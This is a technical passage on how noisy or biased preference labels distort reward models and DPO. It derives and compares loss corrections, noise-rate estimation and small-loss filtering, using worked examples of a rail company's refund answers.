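When ε depends on the pair, the learned reward can rank answers in the wrong order even with unlimited data. The simplest case is a pair whose noise rate exceeds one half. If a judge's length bias flips the label on 60% of the pairs in which the wrong refund answer is much longer, a true probability of 0.90 for the correct answer becomes 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.42, and the fitted margin is −0.32. More labels from the same judge make the model more likely to learn the wrong order.

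The reward model can also rank answers in the wrong order when every noise rate is below one half. Suppose a third refund answer, C, leaves out the deadline but links to the right form. A truly beats B 90% of the time and C beats B 70% of the time, so A is the best of the three. The judge cannot check deadlines and flips 40% of its labels on A against B, but it recognizes the link as useful and flips only 5% on C against B. The recorded probabilities are 0.58 and 0.68, and the fitted margins over B are 0.32 for A and 0.75 for C. Unless the data also compare A with C directly, the reward model scores C above A.

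With enough data, some kinds of instance-dependent noise do not change how the reward model ranks answers. Suppose errors become more likely only because two answers are close in quality, so that the judge picks A with probability σ(m/γ), where m is the true reward margin and γ is a constant above 1. The labels then follow a Bradley-Terry model with every reward divided by γ, which preserves the order of the answers. Errors that depend on a feature such as length may not preserve that order.

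### Why long training memorises wrong labels

The fitted margins above apply to unlimited data. A real dataset usually contains each pair only once, with one label, and a large network can memorize that label.

Suppose 100 training pairs resemble the refund pair, the correct answer is better in all of them, and 20 labels are wrong. If the reward model treats the pairs alike, it gives the correct answer the same margin m over the other answer in each. The 80 correct labels push m up with a total gradient of 80(1 − σ(m)), and the 20 wrong ones push it down with 20σ(m). These balance at σ(m) = 0.8, a margin of 1.39, where the average loss is 0.50. The loss can fall further only if the network learns details that distinguish the 20 mislabelled pairs, such as a customer's name or a spelling mistake. At the balance point, each wrong label has four times the gradient of each correct one, so training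 favours learning these details.

Wang, Liu and colleagues make the same argument from the slope of the loss, which is steepest for pairs that the model ranks against their label. Pan and colleagues call the overfitting inevitable. Their proof splits the expected loss on an example into (1 − ε) times the loss on the true label plus ε times the loss on wrong ones. That mixture alone only shrinks the margin. For memorising to occur, the network must also be large enough to tell individual examples apart and trained enough to do so.

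Once a network has ordered every training pair according to its label, it can still lower the loss by widening the margins, including those of the mislabelled pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that, without a penalty to limit the scale of the rewards, a reward model for graded preferences kept moving the rewards of chosen and rejected responses further apart over all eight passes through the data.

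In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of network size. They drew 16,384 training comparisons from a known reward function and trained networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters, repeating each configuration 50 times. They measured regret, the true reward lost by choosing the action that the learned reward ranks highest instead of the best one. Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose again once they passed a near-optimal size. A wide range of sizes did almost equally well, so size does harm mainly when it is extreme. Language-model reward models are far larger than any of these networks, but they start from pretraining and, as Lambert describes, are customarily trained for one pass through the data, which limits how much they can memorise.

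### Estimated error rates in public datasets

Papers often put the noise rate of preference data at 20% to 40%. The range comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which compiles earlier measurements. In those measurements, the noise rate is 19% to 37% for human labels on MT-Bench, 15% to about 41% for AI judges across datasets, and 21% to 37% for reward models used as labellers.

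Several of these figures measure disagreement rather than error. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 matched the human choice on 78.0% of summary pairs, and the remaining 22% is the AI labels' error rate only if every human label is correct. If two labellers err independently at the same rate ε, they agree on a share (1 − ε)² + ε² of the pairs. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labellers would then imply that each was wrong about 16% of the time, not 27%. Disagreement over near-ties also inflates these rates.

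Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags suspect labels with the help of a model's predictions, on five datasets.

| Dataset | Labeller | Labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The last two rows probably overstate the errors. The analysis is pointwise, and the count for HH-RLHF is about twice its number of pairs, which suggests that each pair was split into one "good" and one "bad" response. But a chosen response may be poor and a rejected one fine, so the predictions of a model given one response at a time will contradict many labels that were correct as comparisons. The low figures may understate the errors. If GPT-4 consistently overrated a certain style in UltraFeedback,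 a model could learn to favor that style and predict the labels well, so Cleanlab would flag few of the wrong ones.

In robotics, a programmed reward can serve as the ground truth for checking preference labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted this reward in 60% of pairs in one dataset of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, and in 55% in another. Random labels would contradict it in about 50%. The paper treats the excess as noise, but people who disagree with the reward more often than chance may well be judging something it leaves out.

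### Preference strength as a diagnosis

*Secrets of RLHF Part II* (Wang and colleagues) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order, to find pairs whose labels might be wrong. It defined a pair's preference strength as the reward of the response labelled as preferred minus the reward of the rejected one, averaged over the ten models. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength. On average, the models still scored the rejected response higher in these pairs after training on the opposite label, so they had evidently not memorised their data.

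The researchers then had GPT-4 label the validation pairs and sorted them by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the strongest group, 54.4% of the pairs near zero and 16.4% of the weakest group. The two replies about a running routine, mentioned earlier, had a strength of 0.0027. A pair in which one reply refused to give a singer's home address and the other gave one had a strength of 9.16.

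Next, the researchers divided the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model from scratch on each. The models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than random guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two scored about 50%, and the rest learned useful preferences. The strongest tenth did not produce the best model. Its training loss fell quickly to zero while its validation loss rose, and they think it was learning surface patterns.

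The worse-than-chance result is not very surprising, because a pair falls into the weakest fifth when its label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data. A model trained only on such pairs would learn the reverse of that pattern, whether the labels or the pattern were right. GPT-4's verdicts are better evidence that the labels are wrong because they come from outside the dataset, though GPT-4 may share some biases with the reward models. The 25% figure is not an estimate of the noise rate, since ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness also produces labels that go against the better response, and the models may be wrong about some of the pairs. The researchers found that reversing the weakest labels improved the reward model, which makes relabelling a plausible remedy.

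### Controlled noise and the learned reward

Luo and colleagues tested ambiguity directly with the same artificial reward function. For between 10% and 80% of the training pairs, they redrew the probability of preferring one action from the range 0.4 to 0.6, regardless of the true rewards. They kept the network at four layers of width 64 and tested it on uncorrupted data. As the share of ambiguous pairs rose, regret increased and varied more between runs. They found the same pattern with two other reward functions.

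Ambiguous pairs have nearly the same effect as uniform label flips, even though their labels are not systematically reversed. If a share q of the labels becomes a coin toss, the recorded probability is q/2 + (1 − q)σ(m), which is the flip formula with ε = q/2. Making 80% of the pairs ambiguous is therefore similar to a noise rate of 0.4. The reward model can still learn the correct order in the limit of unlimited data, but it needs more data to do so. For nearly equal answers, the information in each label is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)², which is 0.04 at ε = 0.4. The 16,384 noisy comparisons then carry about as much information as 655 clean ones. At ε = 0.2 the factor is 0.36, so a developer needs nearly three times as many labels as with clean data.

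Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on regret that is tighter when preferences are clearer. If the best answer is far ahead, errors in the reward rarely change which answer comes first. They assume that the share of questions on which the best answer wins with probability at most 1/2 + t is no more than a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)), where a larger α means clearer preferences. If E is the squared error of the learned reward, the regret is then at most a constant times E^(1/(3 − 2α)). Ignoring the constants, when E is 0.001, the bound is 0.1 without this assumption (exponent 1/3) and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1.

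Pan and colleagues flipped between 5% and 20% of good-or-bad labels on real responses, then trained small networks on top of a frozen language model, using their own method to exclude suspect labels. R², the share of variation in the clean test labels that the scores explain, fell from 0.376 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, but only from 0.474 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.791 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The same noise rate can therefore lower R² much more on one dataset than on another, even with a method designed to resist noise.

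### From noisy labels to the policy's win rate

Gao and colleagues' study of the trained policy is still the most detailed, although its models are small and old. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and they grouped these into four pairs and labelled each pair with the reward model. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained the policy with DPO, and measured how often its responses scored higher than those it wrote before training. They ran the experiment on summaries and on helpful dialogue.

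Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% the policy still beat its starting point more than half the time, and at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it did slightly worse than before training. This fits the flip formula, in which going from 0 to 10% noise multiplies a small margin by 0.8 and going from 40% to 50% removes what is left of it. Heavier KL penalties generally did not protect the policy, and more dropout (randomly disabling parts of a network during training) made the policy worse.

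Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise at equal rates: uniform flips, labels drawn with probability σ(m/γ), and labels from a reward model with normally distributed errors added to its scores. All three did similar harm, and they conclude that the rate matters more than the type. Errors on near-ties should do less damage than errors on clear pairs, but the difference would be hard to see in these experiments. Every type did little harm at low rates, and reaching a rate of 45% on the summaries required raising γ to 8, which spreads the errors over nearly all the pairs. More importantly, none of the three types depends on a feature such as length or formatting, so the conclusion does not extend to a biased judge. In the experiments of Geng and colleagues, roughly one reversed label in five did no measurable harm, while a small but consistent difference in headings badly distorted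 the policy's formatting.

Later experiments in robot control gave broadly similar results. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports tests with flipped labels on four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, with five runs each. Every preference-based method performed worse as the noise rate approached 50%. Kim and Choi trained a separate reward model and policy for each of 100 simulated users with different tastes, once with perfect labels and once with noisy ones from an established robotics benchmark. With conventional training, average user satisfaction fell with noisy labels in three settings (from 0.352 to 0.318, 0.227 to 0.183 and 0.309 to 0.244) but rose in the fourth (from 0.142 to 0.179). With only 12 users, it fell in two settings and rose in two, so the effect of such moderate noise can be hard to distinguish from other influences on a policy's performance.

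## Loss functions that correct for wrong labels

A developer who knows roughly how often the labels are wrong can keep every pair and build the noise rate into the loss. In the formulas below, m is the margin by which the reward model scores the recorded winner above the other answer, and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) is the ordinary loss. If the label were reversed, the loss would be ℓ(−m). The simplest corrections assume one noise rate ε for all pairs.

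### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces each hard label with a soft one that gives 1 − ε to the recorded winner and ε to the other answer. The loss becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m).

Eric Mitchell proposed this for DPO in a 2023 note, and later papers call the result cDPO. For a single label, the loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε, which gives a margin of 1.39 for ε = 0.2. If a network memorises a mislabelled pair, pushing the margin past 1.39 in the wrong direction therefore raises the loss, which limits the damage.

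Smoothing, however, adds to the margin shrinkage that flipped labels cause, because on average it has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time. The correct refund answer truly wins 90% of the time, but with ε = 0.2 it wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons, so ordinary training gives a margin of 1.05. Smoothing lowers the target probability to 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644, which gives a margin of only 0.59.

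### Forward correction

Forward correction leaves the label alone and adjusts the prediction. The reward model predicts the true preference with probability σ(m). Passing this through the flip probabilities gives the chance that the record agrees, and the loss is

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + ε(1 − σ(m))].

A reward model that gives the correct refund answer a 90% chance of being better now predicts a 74% chance that the label favours it. This matches the records, so training leaves the margin at its true value of 2.20. The loss at that margin is 0.30 if the label is correct and 1.35 if it is wrong. The loss cannot exceed −log ε, which is 1.61 here. Because of this ceiling, the loss flattens when the margin strongly contradicts the label. At a margin of −5, the slope has a magnitude of 0.99 for the ordinary loss and 0.02 for the corrected loss.

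In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang and colleagues arrive at the same correction by another route. They take the relation between true and fitted margins from the previous section and substitute it into the ordinary loss. The result is their unbiased reward model (URM) loss,

−log[(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε gives the probability inside the forward-corrected loss, so the two losses differ by a constant and have the same slope everywhere. That slope never exceeds (1 − √a)/(1 + √a), which is one third at ε = 0.2, whereas the slope of the ordinary loss can reach 1. Wang and colleagues also test a version that rescales the loss so that its maximum slope is 1 again and the developer can keep the same learning rate.

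"Unbiased" here describes the reward model that minimises the URM loss. The backward-corrected loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the loss on the correct labels, but the URM loss does not.

### Backward correction

Backward correction combines the losses for both possible labels so that the effect of the flips cancels on average:

ℓ̃(m) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why, let m be the margin in favour of the truly preferred answer. The label is correct with probability 1 − ε, giving a loss of ℓ̃(m), and wrong with probability ε, giving ℓ̃(−m). The expected loss is

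(1 − ε)ℓ̃(m) + εℓ̃(−m)
= {(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m)]} / (1 − 2ε)
= [(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(m) / (1 − 2ε)
= ℓ(m).

The ℓ(−m) terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so the corrected loss on noisy labels equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean labels. This holds for any reward model and any ε below one half.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari, 2013) introduced this estimator for ordinary classification. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adapted it to preference pairs as robust DPO (rDPO), which requires the developer to know ε.

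At a margin of 2.20, ℓ(2.20) is 0.105 and ℓ(−2.20) is 2.305. With ε = 0.2, a correctly labelled pair has a corrected loss of (0.8 × 0.105 − 0.2 × 2.305)/0.6 = −0.628, and a mislabelled pair has 3.038. The weighted average, 0.8 × (−0.628) + 0.2 × 3.038, is 0.105, which equals the uncorrected loss under the correct label.

The negative value is a warning that the corrected loss has no lower bound. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the loss simplifies to ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε). As the margin grows, ℓ(m) approaches zero and the second term keeps falling, in this example by a third for every unit of margin. If a pair has many labels, the wrong ones hold the margin back because each adds a large loss when the margin is wide. But with a single label per pair, a network that memorises the labels can lower its loss indefinitely by widening every margin in the direction of the label, right or wrong. The developer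 therefore has to stop training early or penalise large rewards.

The estimate is also noisier. Flipping the label changes the ordinary loss on this pair by 2.20 and the corrected loss by 2.20/0.6 = 3.67. In general, the correction multiplies the variance due to flips by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

### Which correction gives the better reward model

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with each loss and used them to pick the best of 20 responses from a fixed language model. GPT-5 then compared the chosen response with the language model's default response. The table gives the win rates in per cent. The results for the two smaller models are averages over a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset, each with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels deliberately flipped. The results for the larger models are from UltraFeedback, without added flips.

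| Loss | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.5 | 63.9 | 68.9 | 54.3 |
| Label smoothing | 75.7 | 65.0 | 66.5 | 52.9 |
| Backward correction | 75.7 | 65.9 | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| URM (forward correction) | 79.4 | 70.1 | 72.5 | 64.6 |

Label smoothing made little difference, and backward correction was erratic, as its variance would suggest. URM's advantage also depended on the data. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 40% added flips, URM raised the win rate on summaries from 69.1% to 77.5%, but on dialogue its win rate was 72.6%, about the same as backward correction's 72.4%.

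### Choosing and estimating the noise rate

Wang and colleagues did not estimate ε. They treated a as a setting to tune. To see what a wrong choice costs, suppose the developer assumes a rate ε̂, and let p̃ be the share of labels that favour A over B. Given unlimited labels, both forward and backward correction settle at

σ(m) = (p̃ − ε̂) / (1 − 2ε̂),

as long as the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. The table shows the resulting margins when the actual noise rate is 0.2.

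| True probability that A wins | ε̂ = 0 | ε̂ = 0.1 | ε̂ = 0.2 (correct) | ε̂ = 0.25 | ε̂ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.95 |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 3.89 | no limit |
| 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.88 | 4.60 | no limit | no limit |

Assuming too low an error rate corrects only part of the shrinkage in the margins, while assuming too high a rate stretches them, the clearest ones most, until the model no longer distinguishes an answer that wins 90% of the time from one that wins 99%. In the cases marked "no limit" in the table, the forward-corrected loss flattens out as the margin grows, while the backward-corrected loss decreases without bound. The 20–40% range that Gao and colleagues compiled is therefore too wide to determine which rate to use.

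Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating ε is harmless, and they recommend setting it high enough to cover any likely noise. Their proof assumes that the better answer would always win without noise, in which case an unlimited margin is correct. For preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula in their own appendix gives the stretched margins in the table. Their best-of-20 test would not clearly reveal this stretching because it uses only the order of the scores, whereas a policy trained with a KL penalty also responds to their size.

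A developer can estimate ε from noisy labels alone if the true order of some pairs is nearly certain. For these pairs, σ(m) is close to 1 and the recorded probability is close to 1 − ε, so the share of labels that contradict the true order estimates ε. The rail company could take 500 customer questions and, for each one, pair a proper answer with an answer to a different question. If the judge labels the irrelevant answer as better in 95 pairs, ε is about 0.19, give or take 0.035.

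Without such pairs, the noise and the preference are hard to separate. A recorded probability of 0.74 could mean that A wins 74% of the time and the labels are perfect, or that A wins 90% of the time and a fifth of the labels are wrong. Comparisons among three answers can help, because margins fitted to labels with some flips no longer add up. If A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1, and ε = 0.2, the fitted margins are 0.57 for each of these pairs but 0.99, not 1.14, for A over C. Only correcting with the right ε makes the margins add up again. But the discrepancy is small, so detecting it takes a lot of labels, and any other departure from the Bradley-Terry model would look like noise.

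Estimating the error rate from obvious pairs has a weakness too, because a judge that mislabels 19% of them probably mislabels difficult pairs more often. The company would then undercorrect for wrong labels in most of its data.

### Symmetric losses

Some losses tolerate flips without any estimate of ε. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K at every margin. With a noise rate of ε, its average is then

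(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

For some loss functions, the losses at margins m and −m always sum to the same constant. With such a loss, randomly flipping a fixed fraction of the labels, below one half, multiplies the expected clean loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so the same reward model still has the lowest loss. The simplest example is the sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(m), where the sum is 1: the loss is 0.10 at a margin of 2.20 and 0.90 at −2.20.

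The logistic loss, −log σ(m), fails the condition because its sum ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) rises with the size of the margin, from 1.39 at a margin of 0 to 2.41 at 2.20 and 5.01 at 5. Flipped labels add ε times this sum to the average loss, which penalizes large margins.

The next table compares the losses, with ε = 0.2, on a pair where the reward model favors the truly better answer by a margin of 2.20. The push is the magnitude of the loss's slope. A correct label normally pushes the margin up, and a wrong one pushes it down. The net push assumes that 80% of labels on such pairs are correct.

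| Loss | Loss if label correct | Loss if label wrong | Push from correct label | Push from wrong label | Net push towards true order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.11 | 2.31 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Label smoothing | 0.55 | 1.87 | 0.10 (downwards) | 0.70 | −0.22 |
| Forward correction | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.07 | 0.21 | +0.02 |
| Backward correction | −0.63 | 3.04 | 0.43 | 1.23 | +0.10 |
| Sigmoid | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 | +0.05 |

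Under the sigmoid loss, unlike the ordinary one, a wrong label pushes no harder than a correct one, and the majority wins.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* applies such losses to DPO's margin in a method called SymPO. It proves that a reward minimising a symmetric loss on noisy labels ranks every pair of answers correctly, and that a correct ranking is enough to improve the policy. The second result holds because the best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's learned reward. If the reward ranks the answers correctly, better answers get larger factors, and the average true reward rises.

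The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers can appear, and error rates that are below one half and do not depend on the content. It also covers errors that depend on which answer comes first, because swapping two answers only reverses the sign of the margin. The paper's example of such errors is an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's regardless of quality. This example doesn't quite fit, because that annotator is always right when GPT-4's answer is better and always wrong when it is worse. These errors depend on the content, so shuffling the answers does not remove them.

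Symmetric losses also discard the strength of preference. Whether an answer wins 60% or 99% of the time, the expected sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin between its score and the other answer's grows. The order of the scores can still be right, but their sizes reflect how long training lasted and how hard each pair was to learn.

The researchers tested the losses on reward models using the pairs of handwritten digits mentioned in the previous section. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes and measured how often the model scored the larger digit higher. With the logistic loss, accuracy fell from 89.8% on clean labels to 73.9% at ε = 0.2 and 58.3% at ε = 0.4. With the sigmoid loss, it fell from 91.2% to 85.6% and 68.8%. The ramp loss, a straight-line version of the sigmoid that is flat beyond margins of ±1, did slightly better. The unhinged loss, 1 − m, is symmetric and convex but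 reached only 77.7% even on clean labels. Uniform flips alone should rarely reverse the order that a logistic model learns from plentiful data, so the logistic loss probably did poorly because the model memorised flipped labels over so many passes.

The differences were smaller for language models, which were trained for a single pass on 20,000 pairs. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4o-mini rated the policy's response above a reference response in 55.5% of cases after DPO and 60.7% after SymPO with the sigmoid loss. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 79.6% and 82.1%. The closest competitor, at 58.4% on UltraFeedback and 81.2% on HH-RLHF, was the loss from ROPO (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*). This loss mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses, and the full ROPO method also filters the data.

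In the same experiments, rDPO was no better than plain DPO at any noise rate, even though the researchers gave it the true ε. Wang and colleagues found that rDPO did better, averaging 84.7% against 71.4% for DPO with the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Most of the conflict probably comes from tuning. Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, and on the summaries rDPO beat DPO by 85.9% to 72.2% before they flipped any labels. The existing noise in that dataset may explain some of this gain, but a positive ε̂ also makes rDPO push every margin harder, which could help the policy for reasons unrelated to noise.

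### Flip probabilities that vary between pairs

A single ε cannot correct the ranking when the noise rate differs between pairs. In the previous section, refund answer A beat B in 58% of the records and C beat B in 68%, although A is truly the best of the three. Correcting both pairs with ε̂ = 0.2 gives margins over B of 0.55 for A and 1.39 for C, so C still ranks above A. Correcting them with their actual noise rates, 0.40 for A against B and 0.05 for C against B, gives margins of 2.20 and 0.85, which correctly ranks A first. Those rates are hard to estimate because even unlimited labels on a pair yield only one recorded probability, which depends on both the pair's noise rate and its true preference probability.

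*When Human Preferences Flip* addresses this with flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which is forward correction with a separate flip probability ε for each pair. A logistic model estimates ε from the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities under the policy, and DPO rewards, using the average and absolute difference of each. The slope of the loss includes the factor 1 − 2ε, so a pair with an estimated ε of one half has no effect, and a pair with a higher ε pushes the policy toward the answer labeled worse. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the logistic model and updating the policy.

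The paper proves that the policy converges to the correct policy if the flip probabilities are known, and that the flip model converges quickly if the policy's preference probabilities are already correct. In practice the developer has neither the true flip probabilities nor correct preference probabilities, and the two models could converge together to a wrong explanation of the labels.

In the experiments, the researchers flipped labels with a randomly initialised logistic model of the same kind, adjusted to flip a chosen share of pairs. FA-DPO's own flip model took only the lengths as input. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, the DPO reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama ordered 65.0% of clean test pairs correctly after ordinary DPO and 78.9% after FA-DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained policy beat its starting point in 56.1% of comparisons after DPO and 68.5% after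 FA-DPO. With a 1-billion-parameter model on HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with a wide gap between chosen and rejected answers, accuracy was 58.6% with DPO and 98.8% with FA-DPO. These gains are very large partly because the flips followed a rule that the method could learn. On UltraFeedback without added flips, the 1-billion-parameter model's win rate was 66.9% with FA-DPO and 67.0% with DPO.

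FA-DPO is also poorly suited to a judge that favours long answers. Its features do not change when the two answers swap places, so it assigns the same flip probability whether the label favours the longer answer or the shorter one. It can learn that labels are unreliable when the answers differ greatly in length, but not that the judge picks the longer answer too often.

Robust Preference Optimization gives each annotator an error rate instead. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, the current version of the method, treat the correctness of each label as a hidden variable and estimate it with expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between two steps. One step computes the probability that each label is correct, given the current model:

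w = (1 − ε)σ(m) / [(1 − ε)σ(m) + ε(1 − σ(m))].

The other trains the model on a soft label that gives weight w to the recorded winner and 1 − w to the recorded loser. It then sets each annotator's reliability, 1 − ε, to the average w of that annotator's labels.

With ε = 0.2, a label that agrees with a margin of 2.20 gets a weight of 0.97, and one that contradicts it gets 0.31. The slope of the soft-label loss has magnitude |w − σ(m)|, which is 0.07 for the first label and 0.21 for the second. These equal the slopes for forward correction in the table above, and algebraically the two methods' slopes are equal for any margin and ε. For DPO and ordinary reward models, the method is therefore forward correction with ε estimated during training.

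Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true one if the model's probabilities are already correct and are not all one half. Suppose the true margin is 2.20, so the better answer should get a probability of 0.90, and 20% of the labels are wrong. Starting from an estimated reliability of 0.90, one update lowers the estimate to 0.86, and further updates approach the true value of 0.80. But a model that has fit the label noise gives the better answer a probability of 0.74, which makes the labels look perfectly reliable. To avoid this, the method relies on the initial estimate and on what the model learns across many pairs.

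Cao and colleagues tested the method on two UltraFeedback-based datasets that had no record of who made each label, so they assumed a single annotator. Applying the method to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Much of the Mistral gain depended on the initial reliability, which was set to 0.9. Starting from 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%. In a separate experiment with a small model and some labels deliberately flipped, the estimated reliability closely followed the rate at which GPT-4o agreed with the labels, including when one of two simulated annotators became steadily worse.

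### Estimating noise rates from a few clean labels

Noisy labels alone generally do not determine a separate noise rate for every example, so *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of clean labels, which a developer might get from experts or by having several people label the same response. The method uses pointwise labels and estimates two rates for each response x: μ(x), the probability that a good response is marked bad, and ν(x), the probability that a bad one is marked good. The two rates must sum to less than 1.

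The first stage trains a small network to predict both rates from a language model's representation of the prompt and response. If r is the recorded label, 1 for good and 0 for bad, the estimated rates convert it to a recovered label

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

At the customers' error rates from the previous section, μ = 0.05 and ν = 0.30, a thumbs-up becomes 1.08 and a thumbs-down becomes −0.46. These values average 1 over the labels of a good answer and 0 over those of a bad one.

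To check the predicted rates, Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, which matches one collection of points to another with the smallest total mismatch. They match each noisy example, with its recovered label, to clean examples. The mismatch between two examples is the difference between their labels plus the squared distance between their representations. Training adjusts the network's predicted rates to lower the total mismatch. Matching the labels alone would correct only the overall share of good responses, whereas the distance term encourages each recovered label to agree with the clean labels of similar responses.

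The second stage trains the reward model with backward correction, using the two rates for each response. For a response marked good, the loss is

[(1 − ν)ℓ(good) − μℓ(bad)] / (1 − μ − ν),

and the loss for one marked bad swaps the roles of the labels and the rates. If both rates equal ε, this is the earlier formula.

The experiments used three datasets converted to good-or-bad labels. Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others with probabilities based on the predictions of a separate reward model. The table shows R² on clean test labels. TrainRef, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, also uses the clean labels.

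| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One global rate, backward correction | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Rates per response, forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM (rates per response, backward correction) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating the rates per response accounts for most of the improvement. SelectiveRM, an earlier filter from the same group, reached 0.286, 0.458 and 0.769 without any clean labels, so the clean labels add a moderate gain. The main comparison omits a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, which is an obvious alternative.

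Backward correction beat forward correction here, unlike in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. One possible reason is that CleanRM permits squared error, which makes backward correction the same as ordinary regression on the recovered labels, so the loss is bounded below. Pan and colleagues also stopped training when validation results stopped improving.

They then trained policies against several of the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models. Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.665 after training with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. All these experiments used simulated noise, and Pan and colleagues leave the extension to pairwise labels for future work.

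## Filtering and relabelling suspect pairs

The losses in the previous section use every pair and allow for the chance that its label is wrong. A developer can instead decide which labels to trust, then drop the other pairs, reverse their labels or pay someone to check them. This is difficult because the developer has to recognise wrong labels without knowing the right ones.

### Small losses as a sign of correct labels

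Most of these methods rely on the order in which a network learns. Correct labels tend to follow patterns that many pairs share, so the network fits them early. Random errors follow no shared pattern, so their losses stay high until the network memorises them later. Before that happens, small-loss selection trains only on the pairs with low losses.

If a share ε of the labels is wrong and the reward model's probabilities are accurate, the natural cut-off is a loss of −log ε. When a pair's loss is higher, the model gives the recorded winner a probability below ε, so the label is more likely to be wrong than right. For ε = 0.2, the cut-off is 1.61. The table applies this cut-off to five of the rail company's pairs, early in training.

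| Question | Recorded winner | Margin | Loss | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | Correct answer | 2.0 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Lost luggage | Correct answer | 1.2 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Seat reservation | Slightly clearer answer | 0.3 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Refund deadline | Long answer with the wrong deadline | −2.2 | 2.31 | No |
| Season ticket | Short answer that gives a rare exception | −1.8 | 1.95 | No |

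The filter correctly drops the refund pair, but it also drops the season-ticket pair, whose label is right. The customer had asked about a day lost to a strike, for which season tickets have a special rule. The winning answer gives that rule, while the losing one gives the ordinary refund procedure, which won in hundreds of other pairs. The reward model has not yet learned the exception and may never learn it without this pair. A cut-off of 2 would have kept the pair, but the developer can't tell that from the losses, because a high loss only shows that the model and the label disagree.

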